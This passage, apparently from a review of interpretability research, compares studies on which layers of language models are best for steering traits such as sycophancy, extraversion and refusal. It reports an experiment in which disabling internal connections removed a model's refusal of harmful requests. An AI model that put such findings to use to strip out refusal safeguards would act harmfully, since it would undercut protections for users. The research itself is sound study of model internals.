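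Bhandari and colleagues choose the fixed layer based on changes in next-token probabilities, which is a larger problem for any claim about depth. These changes may have nothing to do with the trait, since a random direction can cause them too. The researchers also add a vector of the same length at every layer, whatever the size of the activations there. In a model whose activations grow with depth, the vector is largest relative to the activations in the early layers.

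*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found no systematic difference between injection layers in Llama 3.3 70B. It added the trait direction at the last token of the prompt. In the main test, the model picked the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them extraverted. The choices changed in jumps as the steering became stronger, so the test could have missed moderate differences between layers. Still, the result shows that steering does not always peak sharply at particular layers, as it did in *PERSONA*. The two studies differ in model size, the tokens they steered and the measure of behaviour, and any of these could explain the different results.

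### Prompt and response directions

The best layer can also depend on where in the text a direction comes from. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, compared two sycophancy directions in Qwen2.5 7B. Both came from pairs of instructions, one asking for sycophancy and the other discouraging it. The prompt direction is the difference in activations at the end of the prompt, and the response direction is the difference in activations averaged over the response. After trials on separate questions, the researchers used layer 15 for the prompt direction and layer 20 for the response direction.

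They then tried to make the model less sycophantic on 300 new questions, and measured how much of the gap between the two instructions each intervention closed. Steering the prompt tokens with the prompt direction closed 54.5%, and steering the response with the response direction closed 21.0%. Doing both closed 74.9%, nearly the sum of the two.

This experiment can't show that sycophancy sits at layer 15 more than at layer 20. As the researchers point out, the two interventions differ in the direction, the layer, the tokens they change, how they change them and how they treat the first word of the reply. Separating the effect of the layer would require steering with each direction at both layers, on the same tokens. The effects of the two interventions add almost perfectly, which suggests that the interventions do different things, so a search for a single best layer would have missed part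 of the available control.

With Raj's result, there are now three recommended layers for sycophancy in this model: 15, 18 and 20. For refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu selected layer 15 and Raj selected layer 18. The differences for each trait come from the method, since the model and the named trait stay the same. They are larger than the differences between Raj's seven behaviours in that model.

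### Changing a trait and computing it

Research on factual knowledge had already shown that the layer where a fact seems to be stored may not indicate where it can be changed. Earlier work had located facts with causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence, restore the original activations one layer at a time, and note where the correct answer returns. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether those layers were also the best places to edit the model's weights. It found almost no relationship between the tracing result for a fact at a given layer and the success of an edit there. *Psychological Concept Neurons* reported a similar result for personality, where intervening on neurons in the layer with the best probe hardly ever changed the model's answer.

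The structure of the residual stream helps to explain why. A steering vector has to do two things to change behaviour. It has to point in a direction that later layers respond to, and there have to be enough later layers left to respond. The first condition probably becomes easier to meet with depth, as the direction that researchers measure comes closer to the form the model finally uses. The second becomes harder. If the first factor grows in proportion to relative depth d and the second shrinks as 1 − d, then

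steering effect ∝ d·(1 − d)

which is largest at d = 0.5 whatever the trait. Real models will not follow such straight lines, but a rising factor multiplied by a falling one tends to peak somewhere in between. Many traits could therefore be most steerable near the middle of a network without any of them being computed there. An exception would be a trait whose direction feeds straight into the choice of words, with no need for further processing. This may be why sentiment remained steerable in the last layers in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment.

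Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested more directly how a steerable direction relates to the model's own computation. They identified the 3,000 connections between components that matter most in building up the refusal direction by layer 15. Disabling these connections lowered the log-odds of refusing harmful requests from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the amount of activation along the refusal direction at each prompt token in layer 15 brought the log-odds back to 4.1, recovering 94% of the drop. The connections therefore affect refusal almost entirely through one direction at layer 15. Their effect can be intercepted there, but the connections lie in earlier layers, so it would be misleading to say that the model produces refusal at layer 15.

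Sycophancy gave a different result, even though steering with the response direction at layer 20 lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 on 64 questions. To test how much the model relies on that direction when an instruction makes it sycophantic, the researchers ran each question with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic instruction, then copied parts of the layer 20 activations from the non-sycophantic run into the sycophantic one. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for a sycophantic answer over a normal one.

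| What the researchers copied at layer 20 | Share of the preference shift removed |
|---|---|
| Only the component along the response direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that component | 48.5% |
| The complete activation | 80.8% |

The three interventions are separate, so their effects need not add up. Still, most of what the instruction changed lay outside the direction that steers sycophancy effectively. Steering with that direction at each layer would show where it has the most influence, but could miss layers that matter more when an instruction makes the model sycophantic.
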